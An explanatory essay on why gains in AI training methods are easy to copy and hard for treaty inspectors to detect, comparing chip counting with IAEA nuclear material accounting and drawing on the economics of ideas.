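# Why AI software progress is easy to copy and hard to detect

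## What software progress is and what an inspector could look for

AI software progress is any improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that reduces the computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Developers can also get better models by using more chips, and in practice they do both at once. Under an agreement to limit AI development, inspectors can count chips, but it is much less clear what they could do about a better method, which is only information.

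*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. Compute means computing power, which comes from specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100. A language model's data is mostly text. Algorithms are the model's internal design and the procedure by which it learns.

Training a model starts with a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are set at random. A program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After billions or trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without repeating the training. A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a training run,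 including the model's design, the mix of text, the settings, and the order of the stages.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is $6 \times N \times D$, where $N$ is the number of weights (or parameters) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A run's FLOP count translates fairly directly into the hardware it needs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) budget $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 3,700 hours on one H100 chip, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. At that speed, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 6.5 million chip-hours, or 3,000 chips for three months.

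### The shifted curve

Plot capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and the result is roughly a rising line. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress with this picture. A better method shifts the line to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift, as a factor, is the compute efficiency gain. In symbols, if the old methods reach capability $f(C)$ with compute $C$ and the new ones reach $g(C)$, the gain is the number $k$ for which

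$$g(C) = f(kC).$$

Suppose a new recipe has a gain of $k = 3$. A developer with $C = 10^{25}$ FLOP can then train a model that used to take $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The product $kC$, here $3 \times 10^{25}$, is the developer's effective compute, although the chips have performed only $10^{25}$ operations. A developer who wants only the old capability can get it with a third of the compute, using 1,000 chips instead of the 3,000 in the earlier calculation. Some researchers call the gain a compute multiplier. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) defines a multiplier of $X$ to mean that one method needs only $1/X$ of the compute of another for the same performance.

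This is a simplification, partly because the new line need not be parallel to the old one. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's gain was 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. An innovation whose gain grows with training compute is scale-dependent, and a figure for its gain means little without the compute at which it was measured.

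Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can greatly reduce the training compute of the second model, but the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the first. Most estimates put the overall improvement from software at several-fold a year, with very wide error bars. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress" because much of this improvement may come from better data.

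### What an advance looks like

Some advances are very small changes. Inside a network, the numbers that pass from layer to layer can drift to extreme values, which makes training unstable. Layer normalisation, a standard remedy, takes the list of numbers at a layer, subtracts their mean from each, and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction did no useful work. They dropped it and divided by the root mean square alone:

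$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2}}\; g_i$$

Here the $a_i$ are the $n$ numbers at the layer and $g_i$ is a scaling factor that the model learns. Across translation, image classification and several other tasks, quality was comparable to that of layer normalisation, and running time fell by 7% to 64%. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes that later models, including Meta's Llama, adopted the simpler version. The percentages are for running time on the networks of 2019, so they don't measure compute efficiency gains for a large model today. But the whole advance is leaving out one step, which an engineer can do in a few lines of code.

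A larger gain came from changing how training compute is divided between model size and text. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so the same compute can train a big model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, varying both model size and the amount of text, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion.

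They then tested the conclusion against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

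The finding is now used as a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had 1 or 2, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers now often exceed the rule on purpose, because a small model trained for a long time costs less to serve. Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

The third case is a filter on training text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of junk. Li and colleagues compared many ways of choosing what to keep. The best was a simple classifier that scores each page by how closely its words and pairs of adjacent words resemble those in a set of good examples. Part of that set came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text performed about as well as Llama 3 8B, on average over 53 tasks,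 and took 6.6 times less compute to train.

That factor overstates the filter's benefit, because Meta gave Llama 3 8B about five times as many tokens per parameter as Li and colleagues gave their model. Some of the difference therefore reflects Meta's wish for a model that takes less compute to run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives a cleaner measurement by comparing filters across more than 500 models trained with $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP. A filter that picked web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions had a gain of 4.7 over unfiltered text and 2.1 over the filter of Li and colleagues, measured on the benchmarks it targeted. When the filter targeted a separate set of benchmarks, it still matched or beat the older filters on the original ones.

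The benefit of filtering data also depends on scale, but it shrinks as models grow, while the transformer's benefit increases. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but sufficiently large models, given enough training, did best with no filter. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text may become the better choice at about $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is a hundred thousand times the compute of the run in the worked example, so a good filter is still worth having for now.

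### Materials, emissions and facilities

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that it typically works by detecting violations. A UN expert panel cited by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described it more broadly as parties collecting and analysing information to judge whether another party is complying. Under this broader description, both an interview with an engineer and an instrument reading count as verification.

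The US National Academies describe monitoring and verification techniques in the nuclear field as tools for detecting "signatures and observables". A signature is an observable physical effect that an activity cannot avoid producing and that an inspector can tie to that activity. If a cheat could avoid producing the effect, an inspector could conclude nothing from its absence. The inspector also needs to tie the effect to the activity, because finding an effect that many innocent activities produce proves very little.

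Signatures fall into three kinds. Materials are things the activity has to acquire, use up or make, and that an inspector can weigh, count or sample. Emissions are what the activity gives off, such as gases, particles, radiation or heat. Facilities are buildings and equipment distinctive enough for an inspector to recognise in a satellite image or on a visit. Making nuclear weapons material involves all three, which is a large part of why nuclear inspection works.

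A big training run also meets this standard reasonably well. It needs chips, uses a lot of electricity, which it gives off as heat, and normally takes place in a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller activities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so an uncounted supply could come from few places. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to relying on finding secret data centres.

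The same standard gives a very different result for the normalisation formula, the 20-to-1 ratio and the text filter. None of them is a material, and each can be emailed or memorised. None needs its own facility, since the same data centre can run the old recipe or the new one. As for emissions, chips draw power and give off heat under either recipe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, but concedes that these devices cannot show what computation the chips are performing.

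The claim at issue is therefore that inspectors can count chips, but software progress changes what each chip can do and gives them no material, emission or facility to find. If the claim holds, then after a threefold software gain, a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP permits what a cap of $3 \times 10^{25}$ would have permitted before, even though the chips haven't changed. A violator also needs a smaller cluster, possibly smaller than any that anyone monitors. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes in support of a halt to superintelligence development, argues on these grounds that chip controls alone would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

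A finished recipe is a text, so it is hard to dispute that it is easy to copy and hard to detect. The research that produces a recipe can be easier to detect, because researchers have to test their ideas and tests use chips. Hoffmann and colleagues needed their 400 models to find a rule that anyone can now apply for free. Scher points out that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer who wants to be sure of an idea needs more compute and becomes easier to detect. A large training run that uses the recipe has the same signatures as any other run of its size. An inspector who could never find a recipe might therefore still find the people and machines at work on one, if the work needs enough of either.

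The question became practical in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures when Willison wrote about it. The signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems work on their own successors, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. As the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, no company or country wants to slow down alone, so each would need a way to check on the others. IFP, a US think tank, finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes thresholds for particular kinds of automated research. Because such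 thresholds would apply to the research itself, counting chips would not be enough to show whether a developer had crossed one.

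## Theory: why an idea can be used by everyone at once

AI methods are ideas in the economist's sense, and economists had worked out most of the implications before anyone trained a language model. They wanted to know why living standards keep rising and whether markets pay for enough research. An inspector checking compliance with an AI agreement has different questions, so some of the economists' results apply better than others.

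### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's. A chip is rival because it can't run one developer's training job while it is running another's. A good is nonrival if any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for anyone. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019) gives the Pythagorean theorem and the Java programming language as examples, and sorts all goods into ideas, which are nonrival, and objects, which are rival. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to letting someone light a candle from yours, which gives them light without reducing your own.

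Excludability, the owner's ability to keep others from using a good, is separate from rivalry. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats rivalry as purely technological, while excludability depends on both technology and law. The code of a computer program is always nonrival, but its owner can make it excludable with copyright or encryption. A good can also be rival but hard to exclude people from, such as a parking space at a shopping centre. Only one car fits in the space, but guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

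Possessing an object is usually enough to exclude others from using it, as when a developer keeps its chips in a locked building. A developer can also exclude others from a training recipe by keeping it secret, but only until somebody outside learns it. After that, nothing about the recipe limits how many people can use it. Governments could forbid developers to publish a method or to train with it, which would change its excludability. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer describes excludability as depending on a policy choice about rules, whereas nonrivalry is a fact about what people are able to produce, so no treaty can remove it.

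### The replication argument

Romer's theory of growth rests on a thought experiment about doubling production. For example, a company that wants to make twice as many computer chips can build a second factory identical to the first, with the same materials and equally good workers. It doesn't have to design the chip again, because both factories can use the existing design at once. Jones allows that the second factory may need its own copy of the blueprint, but he counts that copy as an object and the information on it as the idea.

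A common textbook formula shows the consequence. Let $Y$ be output, $K$ capital (factories and machines), $L$ labour and $A$ the stock of ideas, with $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Doubling capital and labour while using the same ideas gives

$$A\,(2K)^{\alpha}(2L)^{1-\alpha} = 2^{\alpha+(1-\alpha)}\,A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha} = 2Y.$$

Output doubles, as expected with two identical factories. If $A$ also doubles, output is $4Y$. Doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

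The factor of four depends on how one measures ideas. In Romer's example, a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. With 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory. Doubling the engineering time, factories and workers therefore gives 200,000 30-megabyte drives a year, or three times the original storage. The increase is less than fourfold because doubling the design time raised each drive's capacity by only half. The argument still holds as long as output more than doubles.

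The company pays for the 10,000 hours once, whether it makes one drive or a million. An idea is therefore expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy. If competition forced the price of a drive down to what the factory and the workers cost, nothing would be left to pay the engineers. A company that funds its own research therefore has to keep others from using the results for a while to recover its money. This is a good reason to expect AI developers to guard their recipes even when no agreement gives them anything to hide.

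An idea also needs to be discovered only once. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, imagines two identical economies with no contact, whose engineers make the same discoveries in the same order. If one set of engineers shared its results, the other could stop working and the world would produce just as much. AI developers that keep secrets from each other are in a similar position, and probably duplicate many of each other's experiments. A covert project that can get someone else's results doesn't have to run those experiments.

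### Two developers and one method

Suppose developer A has 100,000 chips and developer B has 10,000 of the same kind. A discovers a training method with a compute efficiency gain of 3. In the table, "effective chips" means the number of chips a developer would need to produce the same output with the old method.

| Situation | A's effective chips | B's effective chips | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
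| Before the discovery | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| A hands over 10,000 chips instead | 90,000 | 20,000 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Only A has the method | 300,000 | 10,000 | 30 to 1 |
| Both have the method | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10 to 1 |

A has fewer chips after handing some over, but when B learns A's method, A can still train everything it could train the day before. A does lose the 30-to-1 lead it had while the method was secret, because a lead over someone is rival even when the method that produced it is not. That lead may be worth a great deal in money or military advantage.

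B gains more from the method than from the chips. Matching the method's benefit with hardware would have taken 20,000 more chips, and an inspector who counts chips would have seen B's total rise from 10,000 to 30,000. With the method, the inspector's count for each developer stays the same, both while A keeps the secret and after B has it.

The example assumes a gain of 3 at both scales, but the gains from real methods vary with scale. If the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did, B gets less than a factor of 3 and A stays further ahead. If it shrinks with scale, as with data filtering, B may benefit more than A. B also has to get the method working, and most objections to this theory concern that step.

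### How much there is to copy

People use "stealing an AI system" to mean copying very different amounts of information. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1 terabyte. The other sizes in the table are rough calculations based on 50 characters per line of code and four characters per token. The amount of training text is roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

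| What someone copies | Approximate size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The rule "20 training tokens per parameter" | 30 bytes | a person can say it aloud |
| 1,000 lines of training code | 50 kilobytes | less than a thousandth of a second |
| Weights of a top open-weight model | 1 terabyte | a little over 2 hours |
| Training text of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | 5 to 6 days |

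The largest item is about two trillion times the size of the smallest, but even the largest fits on a handful of hard drives. An item's size mainly affects the chance of catching someone who copies it. A security team might notice a terabyte leaving its network, but it is unlikely to notice 50 kilobytes, and it can't stop an employee from remembering a rule.

The small items can also replace the large ones. Because Common Crawl is public, a developer who knows how a rival filtered it can rebuild something close to the rival's dataset without receiving any of the 60 terabytes. Weights are harder to replace this way, because copying them lets a developer skip the training. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a cluster of only a few. The recipe is useless without chips for training, but it also helps with later models.

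None of these copies changes the original. If someone copies A's code, A's files stay exactly as they were, whereas the theft of 10,000 of A's chips would show up at the next stocktaking. Romer collected cases of this kind from newspapers of the time. Two former Du Pont employees had threatened to reveal how to make Lycra unless the company paid $10 million. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines, whose design General Electric valued at more than $200 million. Neither company lost the use of what the others took.

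Du Pont knew about its leak because the extortionists asked for money. Cases that reach a newspaper or a court are ones somebody noticed, so we can't use them to estimate how many copies went unnoticed. When a physical object is stolen, its absence is evidence of the theft. A computer system may keep useful records of who opened a file, but the owner has to install that security measure, and a clever thief may get around it.

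Easy copying also makes it hard to prove that a copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads many copies of a model over many chips and saves more along the way, so even an honest developer could not easily show a rival state that it had erased them all. Barnett makes the point about weights, but it applies more strongly to methods, because nobody can erase a method from an engineer's memory.

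### Arrow's paradox

Before Romer, Arrow (1962) described in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* why information is awkward to buy and sell, a problem now called the disclosure paradox. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, but by then he has acquired it for nothing.

Suppose an engineer offers B a data filter with a gain of 3. If the claim is true, the filter is worth as much to B as 20,000 more chips. B asks how it works, and the engineer says it scores web pages by their resemblance to posts from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. That answer gives away most of the method, so B can now use the idea without paying for it. If the engineer refuses to answer, B has only the engineer's word for the gain.

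This problem has partial solutions. A legal right to control the information's use would let the engineer disclose it safely. Arrow suggests that without such a right, a buyer might offer the average value of similar information in the past, which would be too much for a bad method and too little for a good one. The engineer could also train a small model privately and show B the scores, but B would still have to guess whether the gain would hold on 10,000 chips.

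Even a successful sale creates a problem for the seller, because the buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and resell it. Arrow didn't think legal protection could solve this completely, because any productive use of information reveals some of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. The boundaries of a piece of information are also hard to define. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, an inventor who then tries chemically related metals is using that discovery, even without using the original metal. Similarly, a developer who hears only that a rival's new filter worked very well has learned that filters are worth re-examining. An agreement that banned the use of a particular method would be hard to apply to such cases.

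Chips normally reach their users through sales, which leave contracts, invoices and shipping records. If methods are hard to sell, as Arrow's paradox suggests, they will mostly spread through publication, conversation and job changes, and an inspector shouldn't expect to find them in a developer's purchase records. An inspector who has to read a method to judge it also learns the method, as Arrow's buyer does.

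### What copying still costs

Not all economists accept that ideas can be shared this easily. Boldrin and Levine (2002), in *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, argue that only ideas embodied in people, machines or goods have economic value. In their view, the fundamental theorem of calculus has value only when somebody knows it. Putting a program in a computer's memory takes time and resources, and anyone who wants to develop the code further must also get a copy and learn how it works. Boldrin and Levine accept that the time and resources needed can be very small. After the first wheel, making another took little effort, but the maker still had to look at one for a while and learn to carve. They argue that needing even a minuscule amount of time or resources to copy an idea can overturn the standard results.

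The main result they want to overturn is that inventors need patents or copyright. In their model, the inventor starts with the only copy of a new good. Each copy set aside for copying yields $\beta$ copies by the next period, and buyers would rather have the good now than later. The first copy therefore sells for more than zero, however large $\beta$ becomes. An inventor whose costs are below that price will go ahead without legal protection. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer objects that the inventor is assumed to take the price as given despite being the sole supplier at the start. That seems to me a serious objection to the model as an account of competition, but this section is not about whether inventors need patents.

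Boldrin and Levine write that an approximation is acceptable when small changes to it don't affect the predictions. Suppose that copying isn't free, and that B has to use a tenth of its chips to adapt A's method. B then has 27,000 effective chips instead of 30,000. A still has 300,000, and the inspector still counts 100,000 chips for A and 10,000 for B. Treating the copy as free is therefore a reasonable approximation for studying how AI methods spread, even if it is a poor one in a theory of patents.

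An idea has no effect until something embodies it. In the formula, $A$ multiplies $K$ and $L$, so a country with no chips gains nothing from even the best method. The method tripled B's capacity because B already had 10,000 chips. An agreement that counts and limits chips therefore still constrains everyone, although the same limit permits more each time the methods improve.

Skill is harder to classify than code. Romer classes the ability to add as rival, unlike a design, because the person who has it can't be in two places at once and training a second person costs as much as training the first. The Growth Economics Blog's *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) disagrees. It argues that the skill of solving differential equations is nonrival because nobody gets worse at it when someone new learns it, and that the years of study only make it highly excludable. A reader objected in the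 comments that if each learner has to repeat the whole effort, nobody has copied anything, just as two farmers who each grow an apple haven't copied an apple.

Both sides of that exchange have a point, but the word matters less here than how much effort the second user needs to acquire something, relative to the first. For the ability to add, this ratio is about 1. For the 20-to-1 rule, it is close to zero. A full training recipe probably lies in between, because some of it is skill, such as knowing from experience when a run is about to fail. Only studies of actual laboratories can show how large that part is. If B hires an engineer away from A to get the skill, A loses the engineer's working hours and will notice the loss. But A's remaining staff still know the method, and now B does too.

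Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, which they call absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. Earlier studies had found that firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. Similarly, students who had already learned one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A brief look at the material is not enough, and a firm that fails to invest in a field early on may be shut out of it later.

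Arrow thought that firms would do too little research, partly because others could use the results without paying. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, show that easy leakage may instead encourage research, since firms also do research to learn from their competitors. If so, an AI developer that expects its rivals' methods to leak has a reason to keep a team capable of using them.

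An idea can therefore be used at once only by those with the necessary background. A government ministry with a warehouse full of chips but no one who has ever trained a large model would get little out of a stolen recipe for some time. It would have to hire people and make its own mistakes, and outsiders might notice both. Developer B, which already trains models on 10,000 chips, has done most of the learning, and because learning is cumulative, each further method should be easier to take in than the last. People designing an agreement would have to worry about developers like B first, and the need for absorptive capacity gives the least protection against them.

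AI methods are also easier to share than most other knowledge because much of an AI recipe is code. In *Human Capital and Knowledge*, Romer says that an idea usually moves from one person's head into a text and then into another person's head, and that both steps are costly. He mentions computer code as an exception because it can create value by running on a machine. B's engineers can run A's filter without knowing why it works, but they will need to understand it better if it fails on their data.

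Absorbing a method may not stay difficult either. Barnett warns that if AI systems can automate AI research, restrictions that focus on human researchers will be far less effective. The weights of such a system would also contain much of the skill that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm had to build up over years. A developer that obtained the weights could copy the ability to use other people's methods along with the methods themselves, and would mainly lack chips.

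## Comparison: what nuclear inspectors can detect and why it works

Nuclear weapons also depend on knowledge that a physicist can carry across a border in his head, yet inspectors have been checking nuclear programmes since the early 1960s. People who want to limit AI by agreement therefore have reason to study how the inspectors do it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field for this purpose. How much of the nuclear experience applies to AI depends on what the inspectors measure.

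Most of these inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to let the agency check their nuclear material through inspections and other measures called safeguards. The agency tries to detect diversion of declared material from peaceful use, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. It offers "credible assurances", not certainty, that a state is keeping its word, and it expects the risk of early detection to deter governments from cheating.

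### How much material, and how fast

To plan its inspections, the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so a finished bomb may contain less.

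The agency also needs to know how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, because an inspector who arrives after the parts are made is too late.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
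| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The agency assumes that the state has already built every factory it needs, rehearsed the process with a substitute metal, and assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts. In effect, it assumes that the state has solved the design problem and needs only the nuclear material.

An advisory group proposed these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and explicitly not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency accepted them on those terms and still uses 8 kg and 25 kg.

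### The material balance

The core of safeguards is bookkeeping. At intervals, the operator of a nuclear plant measures everything on site, and the agency compares the result with what the records imply. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel opens the year with 120 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. According to its books it should have 130 kg. The staff measure what is there and find 129 kg:

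$$(120 + 300 - 290) - 129 = 1 \text{ kg}$$

The missing kilogram needn't mean theft, because powder sticks to pipes and scales are not perfectly accurate. For plutonium fuel plants, the IAEA expects a typical measurement error of 0.5%, or 1.5 kg on 300 kg. If the staff had found only 122 kg, the gap would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity and more than five times the expected error, and the operator would have to explain it.

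Inspectors independently check the operator's measurements by weighing containers, sending samples to a laboratory, measuring radiation, and matching each shipment with the receipt at the other end. Where a site handles whole objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them instead, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero.

The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. A reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the expected error there is about 1%. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium between two stocktakings, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Someone who stole a little each week could keep the total loss within that error and go unnoticed. More frequent stocktaking helps, but the agency also needs evidence that doesn't depend on weighing.

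### Seals, cameras and dust

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material when no inspector is present. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a mark, and some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. If the seal is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again. If a seal is broken or the camera footage has a gap, somebody has to go back and measure, although the agency points out that neither proves anything is missing.

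Inspectors use swipe sampling to look for undeclared nuclear material. They wipe walls and equipment with an ultraclean cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show, for example, that somebody enriched uranium further than the state has admitted, and particles may remain long after the work has stopped. The technique is so sensitive that inspectors first swipe their own hands and clothes, in case they brought particles in.

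The agency can also measure the temperature and flow of a research reactor's cooling water to work out how much power the reactor has actually produced, and so whether it could have made a substantial amount of undeclared plutonium. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes somewhat under a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat, so a 40-megawatt reactor makes roughly one significant quantity in 200 to 250 days. Better software wouldn't let the operator make plutonium much faster than that.

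All this used to apply mainly to sites that a state had declared. In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in states that had comprehensive agreements, most notably Iraq. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement under which a state reports more and opens more places to inspection. The protocol's first annex covers activities at the chokepoints of the nuclear fuel cycle, and its second covers imports and exports of specified equipment, according to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022) from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre on disarmament. Both annexes concern physical things that would be hard to run a weapons programme without.

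### The same balance for an algorithm

We can apply the agency's equation to a training method. In this example, developer A has one secret method and developer B has none. The table first shows the theft of 8 kg of plutonium from the fuel plant, and then the copying of A's method.

| What happened | Opening stock | Recorded receipts | Recorded shipments | Closing stock | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
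| A thief takes 8 kg of plutonium | 120 kg | 300 kg | 290 kg | 122 kg | 8 kg |
| A thief copies A's method | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A openly sells its method to B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B hides the copy it obtained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B discovers the method itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The plutonium theft leaves the owner with less material than its records show, but the secret copying takes nothing from A, so A's stock still matches its records. The honest sale does create a discrepancy, because A records that it has shipped its only method and then finds the method still in stock. In a plutonium plant, that would mean material had appeared from nowhere.

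Copying does leave a discrepancy in B's accounts, but to find it an inspector would have to count the methods that B knows, including those that exist only in its engineers' memories. Even then, he couldn't tell from the discrepancy whether B copied the method or its engineers thought of it themselves, because the last two rows of the table are identical. An agreement that lets B's engineers do research could hardly treat their own idea as a violation.

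The other nuclear inspection tools work no better on AI software. A seal can show that someone opened a server, but A's own engineers have to use the method every day, so it can't be kept under seal. A training run leaves nothing on a chip comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors look for. Log files may remain, but the operator controls them unless an agreement provides otherwise. The agency also stops applying safeguards to uranium once someone has used it up or diluted it too much to recover in practice, whereas nobody could certify that a training method is beyond recovery.

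Chips fit the material balance equation much better than methods do, and in one respect better than plutonium. Chips can be counted one by one, so their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, whereas powder left in the pipes can explain a shortfall of plutonium.

### Tremors that might be earthquakes

Much of the monitoring for a ban on nuclear tests, by contrast, works from a distance. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that seismometers can detect thousands of kilometres away. Explosions may also release radioactive particles and gases, which monitoring stations collect from the air. The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses both kinds of evidence, along with underwater microphones and sensors for very low-pitched sound.

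People can disagree about what physical evidence shows. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, special American aircraft collected radioactive material from the atmosphere. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that analysts disagreed over whether the material came from a weapon or a man-made accident, and that President Truman seems to have doubted until well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb.

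Negotiations for a full test ban failed in 1963 partly because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and inspections would have given each a chance to spy.

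Each proposed number of inspections was, as Daley puts it, a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and no seismologist could have settled it. Suppose that instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Three inspections would give them a 27% chance of visiting at least one test site, and seven would give them a 53% chance. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors, but a government would still have to decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

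The episode is encouraging for AI in one way, since governments did reach an agreement on the tests they could detect reliably. But seismologists had tremors to interpret, and a change to a developer's training recipe gives inspectors no comparable event. Even with a larger quota of inspections, they wouldn't know where to go.

### The nuclear regime's own software problem

Designing a bomb is largely a matter of information too. According to Panda's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Manhattan Project scientists understood even before the first test in July 1945 that keeping a "secret" would not stop the bomb from spreading. The physics was becoming common knowledge, and a determined state could be expected to work out the engineering, though it was difficult. The controls that followed therefore concentrated on material.

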